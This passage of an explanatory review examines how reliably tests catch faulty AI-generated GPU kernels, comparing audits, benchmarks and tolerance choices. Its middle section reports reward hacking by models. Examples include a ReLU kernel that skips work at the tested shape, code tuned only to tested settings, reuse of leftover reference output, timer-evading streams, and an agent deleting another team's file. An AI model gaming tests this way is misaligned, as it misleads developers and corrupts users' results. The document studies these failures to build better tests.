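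The lopsided split, 1,487 against 14, doesn't show that the audit is more than a stricter version of the standard test, although Shah and Shrestha take it as a sign that it is. A merely stricter test rejects everything the looser one rejects and some more, so all the disagreements would run in one direction. The kernels had also been through one acceptance pipeline already, which left few for the standard test to reject. Better evidence comes from their results with KernelBench's newer fp32 tolerance of 0.0001, under which 1,263 kernels still passed the standard test and failed the audit. Tightening the tolerance removed only about 15% of the disputed cases, so most of them must come from conditions the standard test doesn't cover.

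### The 39.5% with and without non-finite values

Because people can argue about any tolerance, Shah and Shrestha put most weight on the kernels that failed in a way no tolerance could excuse. They count 1,043 of these, or 39.5%. Of these kernels, 868 mishandled non-finite values. Another 126 gave different outputs on repeated runs, 25 reused their output memory, 16 caused a GPU error and 62 did not run at all. (Some kernels failed in more than one way.)

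Without the non-finite check, the count falls from 1,043 kernels to 229, or 8.7% of the total. Of those, 78 crashed or never ran, so their faults were not silent. The other 151, or 5.7% of the total, had varying outputs or reused memory. Some of the varying outputs may be harmless, if they come only from differences in the order of additions. The 39.5% figure therefore mostly reflects NaNs and infinities, as Shah and Shrestha acknowledge.

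They still count these kernels, partly because a drop-in replacement has to do what the original module does, and partly because of their own experience. Their kernels produced NaNs twice during development, once when an exponent overflowed and once when a decay factor drifted above 1 and made a model's internal state blow up on long sequences. They noticed both errors because the NaNs reached the output.

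Shah and Shrestha also defend the wider figure of 62.1%. If they delete the non-finite check, 1,132 kernels (42.9%) still have at least one violation. Deleting any other single check changes the 62.1% by at most five percentage points. This is a fair answer to the charge that the whole audit is about NaNs, but the 42.9% depends heavily on tolerances. They report 54.7% after removing the four checks they consider open to dispute over tolerance. That calculation keeps the non-finite check, as well as the checks on varied inputs and new shapes, which also compare values within a tolerance.

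Failures on varied inputs can also differ in severity. For someone running a server, a kernel that is wrong on an ordinary long array is an urgent problem, while one that is wrong only when its input contains the number one million may never matter if the model's values stay small.

### Four defences of the audit

Shah and Shrestha expected the objection that their checks are too strict for any outside kernel to pass. They offer four defences of varying strength.

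They ran the same checks on seven kernels that they had written and verified separately, and all seven passed. This rules out a test that rejects everything. But Shah and Shrestha had used six of the seven to set the tolerances in the first place, and the check on new shapes applied to only one. The check had earlier flagged another of their kernels for accepting arrays with mismatched channel numbers. They fixed that by adding a guard to the kernel and to its reference, after which the check no longer applied to it. So the seven passes say little about whether the 420 shape failures are fair. (Separately, Shah and Shrestha wrote 19 deliberately broken kernels, and the audit rejects all of them.)

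Shah and Shrestha tested the tolerances by adding errors of known size to correct results and looking for the point where each check began to fail. In the check on varied inputs, correct kernels had a relative error of about 0.0000003 against the reference and wrong ones had 0.0024 or more. The threshold was 0.00004, far from both. The check with the specially built input had a much smaller margin, since the smallest real error was only 1.2 times the threshold. These margins were measured on operations whose correct behaviour Shah and Shrestha knew well, and they make it unlikely that ordinary rounding explains most of the failures.

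Shah and Shrestha also defend their audit by running KernelBench's own code on 1,030 of the kernels and comparing the results with those of their reimplementation. The two agreed in 98.5% of cases, which shows that the reimplementation is faithful to the standard test. The comparison can't show that a kernel should have failed the audit, because both are versions of the standard test.

Shah and Shrestha examined by hand 31 kernels that had passed the standard test but failed the audit, choosing them to include every type of failure. They judged 16 to be plainly broken. Eight had real errors whose importance depended on the tolerance, and seven were outside the audit's scope. Of the 16 broken kernels, 11 had failed a check without a tolerance, two had returned a NaN for a finite input, and three had failed a check with a threshold.

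So nearly a quarter of the sample did not hold up as evidence of a fault. That fraction doesn't apply to all 1,487 disputed kernels, because the sample overrepresented rare types of failure. But only one of the 31 belonged to a group that the audit's later filters removed, so some of the 1,487 probably should not count either. A larger random sample, judged by people other than the two authors, would help.

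The results also vary with the kind of operation and the software version. Among reductions, 59.1% failed a check that allows no tolerance, compared with 26.2% of softmax kernels. The audit included only eight attention kernels, far too few to estimate a rate, although attention is central to a language model. Shah and Shrestha repeated the audit with an older version of PyTorch on a sample of 300 kernels, and 68.6% of the 245 that passed the filters had a violation. The same source code can therefore behave differently after a software update, as discussed earlier with Wafer's uninitialised memory.

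### Sakana AI's CUDA kernels

The results differ for kernels from another source. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI published an archive of generated kernels written in CUDA, Nvidia's GPU programming language. Shah and Shrestha audited the first 214 kernels for single-operation tasks that the archive marked as correct and that worked with their tools. One timed out, which left 213.

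All 213 kernels failed at least one check, mostly because they handle only fp32 and the audit also tests 16-bit numbers. Shah and Shrestha reasonably excluded these failures, since the kernels were not designed to support them. That left 43 kernels (20.2%) with a violation. Of these, 37 failed on new shapes, nine treated subnormal numbers differently from the reference, four gave varying outputs, and only one returned wrong values on varied inputs. Six kernels failed more than one check. The breakdown lists no failures of the non-finite check, the most common failure among the Triton kernels.

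Measured by the same method, the share of kernels with wrong values on varied inputs is 23.6% in one collection and 0.5% in the other. The reason for the gap is unclear, because one sample is the first 214 suitable entries of an archive rather than a random selection, and the collections differ in their languages, tasks and the systems that produced the kernels. Still, the rate from Dr. Kernel's collection would have been a very poor estimate for Sakana's kernels.

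### New values at the same shape

In July 2026, researchers at Meta and Stanford published *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a test that changes the input values but never the shapes. They had seven models write five kernels for each KernelBench problem. The models were GPT-5.5, three versions of Claude, two of Gemini, and Kimi K2.6. They wrote each kernel in a single attempt and could not revise it after seeing an error.

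Zhang and colleagues used a version of KernelBench whose input values lie between 0 and 1. They tested the kernels on these inputs and on three hidden variations, made by multiplying the same numbers by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. A kernel had to match the reference on all four, within a tolerance of 0.001 for fp32. Multiplying by −1 revealed the most failures, such as a ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged, which is correct only when no value is negative.

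The other variations exposed subtler errors. GPT-5.5 wrote a normalisation kernel that computes the variance as the average of the squares minus the square of the average. The formula is mathematically correct, but rounding can erase the difference when the two numbers are nearly equal. For example, if some numbers average 1,000 and have a variance of 0.01, the average of their squares is 1,000,000.01, which rounds to 1,000,000 in fp32, so the computed variance is 0. The kernel's largest error was less than 0.0001 on the original inputs, 0.236 with the inputs tripled, and 0.089 with the inputs divided by 100.

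The hidden inputs exposed a wrong kernel on 35 of KernelBench's 250 problems, or 14%. The paper's headline figure of 11.6% covers only 29 of these, because it leaves out six problems on which a second correction, to the way KernelBench measures speed, also made a large difference. Of the 35, 26 were single operations, seven were chains of operations and two were whole models.

Both percentages are shares of problems, not kernels. A problem counts if at least one of the seven models wrote a kernel that passed on the original inputs and failed on another set. Seven models and 250 problems make 1,750 combinations. If only one model failed on each of the 35 problems, 2% of combinations would be affected. The share would reach 14% only if all seven models failed on all 35. Zhang and colleagues describe the 11.6% as problems where models relied on exploits specific to the input distribution, but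 their count includes any failure on the hidden inputs, even unintentional numerical mistakes like the variance formula.

Four sets of inputs still aren't enough to catch every wrong kernel. One of Kimi K2.6's kernels computes a hinge loss, an average that measures how well a 32,768 by 32,768 table of predictions matches a list of labels. The kernel applied the labels to the rows instead of the columns. It passed all four tests, and the mistake went unnoticed until AI judges read the code. The output is a single average over about a billion random entries, so pairing labels with the wrong predictions barely changes it, though it would change the result a great deal with real predictions.

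### Which failures count in a server

Zhang and colleagues would not count two of the most common failures in Shah and Shrestha's audit. They call differences in NaN handling "arguable correctness issues", and their test inputs contain no NaNs. They also consider fitting a kernel to one shape a legitimate optimisation, so they kept the shapes fixed.

Their example is a kernel by GPT-5.5 that loops over exactly 64 channels. Because this number is fixed, the compiler can write out the loop as a straight sequence of instructions and keep intermediate values in the chip's fastest storage. The kernel ran 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch. With more than 64 channels it would silently ignore the rest, but the problem specifies 64, so Zhang and colleagues accept it.

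These choices greatly affect the rates. Ignoring non-finite values reduces the audit's rate from 62.1% to 42.9%. Ignoring shape failures would reduce the rate for Sakana's kernels proportionally more, from 20.2% to at most 5.6%. Of the 43 kernels with a violation, six had no shape failure and at most six others had another fault as well, so at most 12 would still have a violation.

In an inference server, the model's design fixes the number of channels, or the number of values that represent each token. A kernel can safely rely on that number, preferably with a check that rejects any other value. Batch size and text length, however, vary from one forward pass to the next. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), an Nvidia benchmark with 235 problems, tests a typical problem at 16 combinations of sizes, with batches of 1 to 64 and lengths of 128 to 8,192. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels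 Production-Ready?* (2026) goes further by drawing its problems from records of production traffic.

At an unfamiliar shape, some kernels only slow down, as *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) found for layer normalisation. Others do not run, which engineers will notice and can handle by switching to another kernel. The dangerous ones return wrong numbers. The audit's 420 shape failures include kernels that did not run as well as those that returned wrong values, and the audit varies width along with batch size and length. Some of the 420 may therefore be kernels that a server could use safely for one model.

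For a server whose batch sizes and lengths vary, Shah and Shrestha's definition is still the better starting point. A kernel that is right at only one length is useless there, however fast, and Zhang and colleagues' test can't distinguish it from one that works at every length. Shah and Shrestha's strictness about NaNs also suits a server, but a wrong value at a new length is the more serious fault, because it corrupts requests that would otherwise have succeeded, whereas a swallowed NaN does harm only after something else has gone wrong.

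### Many shapes and combined kernels

The rate was much lower in a search that tested many input sizes from the start. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Amazon in which agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 wrote kernels for all 235 of Nvidia's problems. A kernel counted as correct only if it passed at every size the benchmark specifies, about 17 per problem on average. When a kernel became the fastest so far in its search, an automatic check usually reran it on sizes outside the benchmark and on extreme or specially structured inputs. Of the kernels checked this way, 95.9% passed, 1.8% failed, and the rest got neither verdict.

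One of the failures was a kernel for the backward pass of an attention block, which ran 5.73 times as fast as the benchmark's baseline. It did some multiplications in fp16, although the task called for fp32. It passed at all the official sizes, but its rounding error grew with the length of the sums and became too large at some of the additional sizes. A more precise version ran only 4.17 times as fast as the baseline, but the agents continued from that version and eventually reached 15.20 times.

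The 1.8% is evidence, but not proof, that testing at many sizes leaves fewer faults behind. Other differences from the earlier-described studies may also have lowered the figure: the model was newer, the agents could revise their work, and the system notified them when a leading kernel failed the extra check. Qu and colleagues also checked only the leading kernels, about one candidate in 40, and they say their work doesn't show that the kernels are correct on all inputs.

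Kernels that pass when tested one at a time can give wrong results when combined. *FastKernels* (2026) reports on 71 larger agent-written kernels, each made up of smaller components, that had outperformed the production versions. When the components were also generated kernels, 26 of the 71 (37%) gave wrong results. For the agent Codex, 13 of 18 did. When the agents instead generated the kernels in sequence, so that they could optimise for the combination, they produced 80 correct and faster kernels, compared with the 45 that had stayed correct when combined. The failures may have occurred because small deviations, each within its own tolerance, added up, or because the components relied on properties of their inputs that held only for the original code. An inference server runs kernels in combination, so the 37% is relevant here, although it doesn't measure how often the test accepts a single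 faulty kernel.

An earlier estimate relied on AI-written tests. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) sampled three generated kernels for each of KernelBench's single-operation tasks, then asked OpenAI's o3-mini to look for flaws in them and write a test for each suspected flaw. One kernel that KernelBench had accepted mishandled the results its threads exchange through shared memory. Zhang and colleagues cite the overall result as a 31% overestimate of correctness. The figure depends on how good o3-mini, a model long out of date, was at finding flaws and writing valid tests.

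*KernelBenchX* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested kernels on normal inputs and on inputs in which one value in a thousand was multiplied by 50. It reports only the share of compiled kernels that passed every test, which was between 16.8% and 50.0% for the four methods that produced any correct kernels. We therefore can't tell how many kernels passed on normal inputs but failed on the outliers. In one of the reported failures, an agent that had to average some exponentials made the same mistake with the empty slots as in Sarkar's planted softmax bug, which shows that the planted bug was realistic.

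*Measuring the Checker* (2026) uses 124 rules to introduce faults into working kernels. Counting how many of these faults a test catches measures the quality of the test. Predicting how many faulty kernels get through would also require knowing how often models make such mistakes, which this method does not show.

The rates in the table below are for kernels from training data, a public archive and benchmark runs, not for merged production code. Most of these kernels had not been through the review and additional tests that a server's developers may require. No one has published a comparable rate for generated kernels that passed such review and tests.

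| Source | What the rate is a share of | What counts as faulty | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and Shrestha | 2,638 Triton kernels with a recorded speed-up | Any violation, or failure to run | 62.1% |
| Shah and Shrestha | The 2,472 of these that passed the standard test | Any violation, or failure to run | 60.2% |
| Shah and Shrestha | The same 2,638 kernels | Any violation except in non-finite values | 42.9% |
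| Shah and Shrestha | The same 2,638 kernels | A failure that involves no tolerance | 39.5% |
| Shah and Shrestha | The same 2,638 kernels | A failure that involves no tolerance, except in non-finite values | 8.7% |
| Shah and Shrestha | 213 CUDA kernels from Sakana AI's archive | Any violation not due to 16-bit formats | 20.2% |
| Shah and Shrestha | The same 213 kernels | Wrong values on varied inputs | 0.5% |
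| Zhang and colleagues | 250 problems, seven models | At least one model's accepted kernel fails on changed input values | 14.0% (11.6% without problems also affected by the speed correction) |
| *FastKernels* | 71 larger kernels that beat the production versions | Wrong results once the components are also generated | 37% |
| Qu and colleagues | Leading kernels that had passed at many sizes and were then rechecked | Failure at further sizes or on extreme inputs | 1.8% |

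## Do models learn to pass the test without doing the work?

GPT-5.5 wrote two kernels for Zhang and colleagues that failed for different reasons. The normalisation kernel contains an honest mistake, because it carries out the whole computation but uses an imprecise variance formula. The ReLU kernel skips the computation for the one array that the test uses. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a test by exploiting how it measures instead of doing the intended work.

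### A ReLU kernel that does nothing

KernelBench's ReLU task uses an array of 4,096 rows and 393,216 columns, filled with random numbers between 0 and 1. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the array has none, so the correct output is identical to the input.

GPT-5.5's code checks whether the array has exactly 4,096 rows and 393,216 columns. If so, it returns the input without computing anything. Otherwise it runs a correct ReLU kernel. The code passed the standard test with a recorded speed-up of 374 times, the highest in the study. When Zhang and colleagues reversed the sign of every input, the correct output was zero everywhere, but the kernel's output was off by as much as 1.

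Testing at other shapes would not have caught this kernel, because it runs the correct code at every other shape. Only a test that keeps the shape and changes the values would expose the shortcut.

Zhang and colleagues call the shortcut deliberate and think the model included the correct code to pass tests with other shapes. The code fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. The prompt showed the model how the test generates its inputs. A model asked for the fastest kernel could have taken this as a description of every input the kernel would receive, which would make skipping the work a legitimate optimisation.

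A model's written reasoning often doesn't show whether it meant to cheat. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes Kunvar Thaman's finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes include an explicit rationale. Thaman takes this to suggest that models often present exploits as legitimate problem-solving. In other cases, according to MIRI, agents reason explicitly about fooling the grader, sometimes while referring to instructions not to. Someone deciding whether to merge a kernel doesn't need to know the motive, since a ReLU that lets negative numbers through is wrong whatever the model was trying to do.

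### Why training and search favour shortcuts

A search generates many candidate kernels and keeps the ones with the best scores. Reinforcement learning changes the model so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Both depend only on the score, not on what the developers meant by it. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that models will learn unintended solutions that earn a high reward unless developers design training tasks carefully.

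The scoring rule for Kevin, a kernel-writing model from 2025, shows how strong this pull can be. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, gave an incorrect kernel a score of 0 and a correct one

S = 0.3 + (PyTorch's running time) / (the kernel's running time)

A correct kernel that runs 1.1 times as fast as PyTorch scores 1.4, while one that passes the correctness test and appears to run 374 times as fast scores 374.3.

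In the simpler of the two training methods that Baronio and colleagues tried, the model writes 16 kernels for each task. The training algorithm subtracts the average score from each kernel's score and divides by the standard deviation. It then makes kernels with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. Suppose 15 correct kernels run at 1.1 times PyTorch's speed and one kernel uses the ReLU shortcut. The shortcut raises the average score to 24.7, so the kernel that uses it ends up with +3.87 and each correct kernel ends up with −0.26, which makes the correct kernels less likely.

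Baronio and colleagues found that a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, hacked the reward and failed to learn the task. Their explanation is that a model must be good enough at the start to earn some reward without hacking. When they gave partial credit to kernels that merely compiled or ran, the model produced kernels that compiled but weren't necessarily correct.

The developers switched to a stronger base model, QwQ-32B, and added strict rules that rejected known tricks, such as copying the reference. On 100 tasks not used in training, the model found at least one correct kernel for 82% of tasks, up from 56%, and the average speed rose from 0.53 to 1.10 times PyTorch's. Because these scores came from a standard test, some of the kernels may have faults that the test can't detect. The result still suggests that training on test scores can teach real skill if developers block the obvious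 shortcuts.

### Tricks that developers have found

Many shortcuts return the right answer but don't use a new kernel to compute it. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes several that appeared while the model was learning to write kernels. One program calls PyTorch's own LSTM, the operation it was supposed to replace. Another calls the library and then passes the result through a custom kernel that copies it unchanged. Others define a kernel and never call it, or run one and ignore its output.

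In a server, such code gives the same results as the library, so the harm is wasted effort and extra code to maintain. But it can look like an improvement. KernelBench timed PyTorch's matrix multiplications at full fp32 precision, so code that merely called Nvidia's matrix library in the faster TF32 mode appeared to beat PyTorch. When Zhang and colleagues also let PyTorch use TF32 and added their hidden inputs, the average speed-up of GPT-5.5's kernels fell from 1.43 times to 0.88 times.

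Reusing the reference's output is more dangerous, because the kernel may compute nothing. As described earlier, a new array can occupy memory that still holds the right answer. Outside a test, no reference runs first to leave the answer there, so such a kernel returns garbage. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced its AI CUDA Engineer, a system that searches for faster kernels, and reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. Within days, outside users found that some of the results did not hold up. The company then acknowledged that its system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which in a number of cases let kernels avoid the correctness check. It tightened the evaluation and began revising its paper.

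Some kernels instead do work that the timer misses. A GPU takes its work from queues called streams, and a benchmark usually times a kernel by placing a start marker and an end marker in one of them. If the kernel puts its work in a different stream, the GPU can reach the end marker before that work is finished. CUDA-L1 reports that its model, another one trained by reinforcement learning in 2025, wrote code that did this.

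Lin and colleagues describe a variant from Nvidia's benchmark that may have been an accident, since a forgotten argument would produce the same code as a deliberate exploit. To reduce overhead, a program can record a sequence of GPU operations once and then replay it. One agent's code didn't pass the stream to its kernel, so the recording stayed empty. The kernel ran during the recording step and filled the output with correct numbers, which passed the correctness check, but the timer then measured replays that did nothing.

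Other agents wrote kernels that stored state between calls. This makes them faster in a benchmark, which times the same operation repeatedly. If such a kernel identifies a repeated input only by its shape or memory address, a server could return an old answer to a new request. Lin and colleagues counter this by running several correctness trials on fresh random inputs. They also clear the GPU's cache before each timed run.

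KernelBench v0.1, released later in 2025, listed similar tricks. The Scaling Intelligence Lab wrote that new exploits kept appearing after it had fixed the known ones, and that they were often harder to detect. It advised users to inspect any high-scoring kernel by hand, even after running every automated check. That would cover a kernel with a 374-fold speed-up, but a shortcut that makes a kernel only 1.3 times as fast would not stand out.

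### Branches for the tested settings

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) examines what happens when a model repeatedly revises a kernel using test results. The experiment used 22 tasks from scientific computing and cryptography, written for the GPU of an Apple laptop chip. In each run, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5 revised one kernel for 10 to 15 rounds. After every round, the model received the kernel's speed and correctness at a few settings, such as array sizes or the modulus of the arithmetic. The system kept the new version only if its overall score improved. Gallego then ran the last version kept at one setting that had not been used in the search.

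No prompt told the models to cheat, and the task specifications required code that works at any setting. In 53 runs, the final kernel was at least 5% faster than the starting one at the tested settings. In 16 of these (30%), the improvement did not carry over to the held-out setting. Seven of the 16 show the range of causes:

| Task | Model | Speed-up at tested settings | Speed-up at held-out setting | Cause |
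|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumcheck, a step in cryptographic proofs | Opus 4.7 | 8.14 | 0.90 | Fast code only for the tested degree, 2 |
| Three-dimensional Fourier transform | GPT-5.5 | 2.95 | 0.23 | Fast code for particular sizes, a slow method for the rest |
| Multiplication in a binary field | Opus 4.7 | 2.10 | 0.34 | A routine that overloads the chip's registers in an untested mode |
| Sorting numbers into buckets | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.87 | 1.02 | A method that suits only evenly spread data |
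| Lookup check in cryptographic proofs | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.5 | Wrong result | A wrong constant in code that no test ran |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method | Opus 4.7 | 10.6 | Wrong result | Separate cases for dimensions 8, 16 and 32 |
| Number-theoretic transform | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.40 | 1.01 | Memory speed already at its limit |

Gallego attributes nine of the 16 failures to code tuned only for the tested settings, three to methods that happened to suit the test data, and two to wrong results in untested code. The other two did not indicate a problem, because the held-out setting left no room for improvement.

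Only two of the 53 kernels, about 4%, gave wrong answers, so most of the 30% is lost speed, which matters to whoever pays for the chips but does not corrupt a user's answer. Even the two wrong kernels are hard to classify cleanly as mistakes or hacks. Gemini's constant was off by five units in about 8.6 billion, which looks like a slip. It went uncorrected because the search rewarded only the code next to it and the feedback never showed that this branch was broken.

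Models sometimes named the benchmark when explaining their choices. Opus 4.7 described its sumcheck change as a fast path for "the benchmark case". The specification prohibited fixing values such as the degree at compile time. The kernel meets this requirement because it reads the degree at runtime, but it then branches on that value. In the binary-field task, by contrast, the model never mentioned the untested mode in ten rounds of reasoning, and the code contains no suspicious branch.

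The 30% also leaves out some gaming. Three of the specifications mistakenly revealed the held-out setting, and models wrote special code for it. For instance, one encryption task's specification gave the modulus as "3329 or 8380417". The search tested only 3329, but GPT-5.5 wrote separate fast code for each number, so the kernel passed the held-out check. Gallego reran the three tasks with and without the disclosure, and all four pieces of special code that had depended on it disappeared when it was removed. GPT-5.5's held-out speed on the encryption task fell from 2.31 to 0.68 times the starting kernel's. Across the three tasks, however, the share of kernels that passed the held-out check hardly changed.

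These results come from one type of chip and one run per task-model pair, so the 30% is a rough figure. When Gallego repeated three of the runs, the sumcheck kernel again lost speed at the held-out setting, this time because of a different piece of special code. The binary-field speed-up did not appear in the repeats.

### Few hacks among the survivors

Zhang and colleagues found much less gaming among kernels that had already passed the team's tests on hidden inputs. They gave the code of the 453 kernels that were still faster than PyTorch to two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Both flagged the same six. A manual review cleared two, whose only peculiarity was fixed-length loops, and left four hacks, or 0.9% of the 453. When the models wrote those kernels again from prompts that did not show the test inputs, none of the four hacks still worked.

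This result is encouraging for anyone building tests, because a fairly easy change of input values left few hacks that a reader of the code can recognise. It doesn't show how often models cheat, because the hidden inputs had already removed the ReLU kernel and others like it, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how many of those were hacks rather than mistakes. The count also excludes kernels that only one judge flagged. The judges had written some of the kernels themselves, so they may have overlooked the same problems when judging as when writing.

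The 0.9% and Gallego's 30% also measure different things. Zhang and colleagues gave their models no feedback and accepted code fitted to one shape, while Gallego counts a kernel as a failure if its speed-up disappears at another setting. Repeated feedback may well explain part of the gap, but neither study isolates its effect.

Newer models differ widely in how often they cheat on other work. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the security company Gray Swan, reports the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 14.1% for its predecessor Opus 5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The estimates are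 rough, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5.

Gray Swan does not present these figures as results for kernels, and its definition of cheating is broader than exploiting a test. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a file another team was still using. A kernel team therefore can't use the figures to estimate how many of its candidates will be hacks. The figures suggest that the choice of model matters a lot, and that results for models from early 2026 may not carry over to their successors.

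### Letting an agent iterate against merge tests

Suppose a team gives an agent its merge tests and lets it revise a kernel until they all pass. Each result tells the agent something about the tests, and the version that survives is partly one that suits them. Gallego calculates how much confidence remains. Let the tests cover N settings drawn at random from those the kernel will meet in use, and let B be the difference between the best and worst possible scores. If the agent has received k bits of feedback, then with probability 1 − β the kernel's average test score exceeds its true average by no more than

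r = B · √( ((k + 1) · ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / 2N )

If the agent learns only whether the new version beat the old one in each of ten rounds, k is 10. With three settings and 95% confidence, r is then 1.33 B, which is more than the range of scores, so the bound guarantees nothing. Reducing r to a tenth of the range takes about 530 settings. If the agent instead receives up to 1,920 bits over the ten rounds, as in Gallego's system, it takes about 67,000.

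The formula allows for the worst possible agent, and an ordinary one will usually do less damage. Still, for a pass-or-fail test, an r of 0.1 means a kernel could pass at all 530 settings and fail at up to 10% of those it runs at in production. Merge tests are also rarely a random sample of real traffic, so the actual guarantee is weaker.

The team can guard against this by withholding some tests from the agent and running them once, on the final kernel. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the agent sees the failures, the model could adjust its output to the failing inputs without fixing the underlying fault. Amazon's system, described earlier, told its agents when a leading kernel failed an extra check. Such feedback helps agents repair real errors, but the team then needs fresh inputs for the final decision.

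Held-out settings also have to be hard to guess. Two of GPT-5.5's kernels in Gallego's study had special code for sizes such as 256 and 1,024. Held-out sizes of 192 and 1,536 exposed them because neither is a power of two. Models can guess a standard value, such as a common hash length, from public knowledge, so keeping the sizes secret would not have been enough on its own. For an inference server, odd batch sizes, unusual text lengths and data recorded from real requests are harder to guess.

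Banning branches would rule out good kernels, which often contain separate code for different sizes. The team needs to check that the code for untested settings is also correct and reasonably fast. In one of Gallego's tasks, Opus 4.7 sent both data widths through the same well-tuned code, and its speed-up was 17.3 times at the tested settings and 17.5 times at the held-out one. A simple text search finds branches on tested values, and a reviewer can then ask for a test of each branch. The search misses kernels such as Opus 4.7's binary-field multiplication, whose slowdown appears only when someone runs it in the other mode.

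*EvilGenie* (Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a language model judge was highly effective at detecting unambiguous reward hacking on ordinary programming problems, and that hidden tests added very little. The agents in that study could hard-code answers or edit the test files, which is easy to see in the code. A slightly wrong constant in a kernel is harder to spot, so kernel teams have more reason to use hidden tests alongside an AI judge.

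A team can also attack its own tests. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built BenchJack, a system that uses coding agents to look for ways to score well on a benchmark without doing the task. A team could apply the same approach to merge tests by having an agent try to get a useless kernel accepted. If the agent succeeded, the team could fix the hole before starting the real search.

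## Which stronger tests catch more, and what do they cost?

The standard test, KernelBench's five random inputs, misses some kinds of bug far more often than others. *Measuring the Checker* introduces faults into working kernels and counts only the 7,384 that at least one valid input can expose. The standard test missed 16.9% of these overall. It missed 8.7% of arithmetic faults, such as a plus turned into a minus, but 22.9% of faults at array boundaries, 27.8% of faults in synchronisation between threads and 78.6% of faults in numerical precision.

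Two well-chosen inputs caught far more faults than five random ones. For each task, the researchers picked the pair that exposed the most faults, typically one ordinary random input and one aimed at a particular weakness. These pairs caught 98.0% of the faults at the same tolerance, and 94.8% of faults that weren't used to choose them. A team with a new kernel has no record of which inputs expose the most faults, but general knowledge of kernels' weak spots also helps. The researchers told a language model which kinds of fault go undetected and how large the inputs could safely be. The model's inputs caught 61.0% of 1,154 faults that the standard test had missed, compared with 21.6% for random extreme values.

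### Sizes that leave a block partly empty

*Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs* (Sarkar, 2026) measured how array sizes affect whether a test catches faulty kernels. The study ran each of the ten faulty and 16 correct kernels from Sarkar's earlier experiment eight times with each of seven ways of generating inputs. With small odd sizes such as 1, 3 and 7, the test caught 62 of 80 faulty runs, compared with 51 for regular sizes such as 128, 256 and 512, and 57 for a mixture. None of these three methods rejected a correct kernel in 128 runs each.

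The difference was largest for the two softmax kernels that mishandle the end of a row. Tests with regular sizes never caught either bug, while tests with small odd sizes caught one in every run and the other in 62% of runs.

Small sizes can also hide bugs. One attention kernel left out a factor of 1/√D, where D is the length of the lists of numbers that attention compares. Small odd sizes caught the bug in 25% of runs, and the mixture caught it in 50%. When D is 1, the factor is also 1, so leaving it out doesn't change the output. Similarly, a matrix multiplication that overwrites its running total gives the right answer when there is only one product to add. A test therefore needs both kinds of size. This requires a few extra runs and caused no false alarms in Sarkar's data. It is the easiest improvement to recommend, although eight runs per kernel give only rough percentages.

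### Extreme and non-finite values

Sarkar also tried adversarial values, a mixture of zeros, tiny numbers, huge numbers, NaNs and infinities. The test then flagged 99% of the faulty runs, but also 120 of the 128 correct ones, because it rejected any output that contained a NaN, even where the reference also returned a NaN. The 99% is therefore weak evidence that the test detects bugs, since most of those runs would have failed even without a bug.

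The exact matching in Shah and Shrestha's audit avoids this problem because it accepts a NaN wherever the reference also has one. It takes one extra run. It also rejects kernels whose developers never promised to handle such inputs, so the team has to decide beforehand whether kernels must match the reference on them.

Large finite inputs can make a correct kernel fail a test. *Measuring the Checker* gives an example in which a kernel sums 4,096 terms with mixed signs. When the researchers multiplied the inputs by 300, a correct kernel exceeded KernelBench's tolerance. The rounding errors grew with the terms, but the terms largely cancelled, so the total stayed comparatively small, and so did the tolerance, which depends on the total. Inputs that all have the same sign can be much larger without causing this failure. The researchers also rebuilt Sarkar's random tester from its published description,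 with values spanning six powers of ten, and it rejected correct kernels 107 times.

Some bugs appear only at one exact input value. *Racer* (2026), which reports 82 bugs in 2,408 kernels from 41 libraries, describes one in hardshrink, an operation that replaces small numbers with zero and keeps the rest. With the default threshold of 0.5, PyTorch replaces an input of exactly 0.5 with zero, but the faulty kernel keeps it. Random inputs are very unlikely to contain exactly 0.5, at any array size. A tester who knows the threshold can add it to the inputs, but this works only for special values someone has thought of.

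### Tolerances calibrated on correct kernels

When a correct kernel fails a test, developers can make it pass by loosening the tolerance. In *Beyond atol and rtol*, Shi (2026) searched the histories of 11 open-source kernel libraries and estimates that developers loosened tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they tightened them. One test in the inference server vLLM set both its absolute and relative tolerances to 0.5.

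Sarkar proposes measuring the tolerance instead of guessing it. For each operation and number format, the tester runs a correct kernel many times and records the largest error in each run. The new absolute tolerance is 1.5 times the 95th percentile of these errors. For a softmax in fp16, this reduced the tolerance from 0.02 to 0.000023.

With the new tolerances, the test caught 2,034 of 2,467 faulty cases, up from 1,805. False alarms rose from 0 to 20 among 1,882 cases with correct kernels. The gain came mainly from the softmax bugs. In fp16, the test caught one of them in 145 of 219 cases, up from 62. Calibration did not change detection of the GELU kernel with the missing factor, which the old tolerance already caught in 96% of cases. Calculating the tolerances takes seconds once the runs exist, but it requires a correct kernel for every operation.

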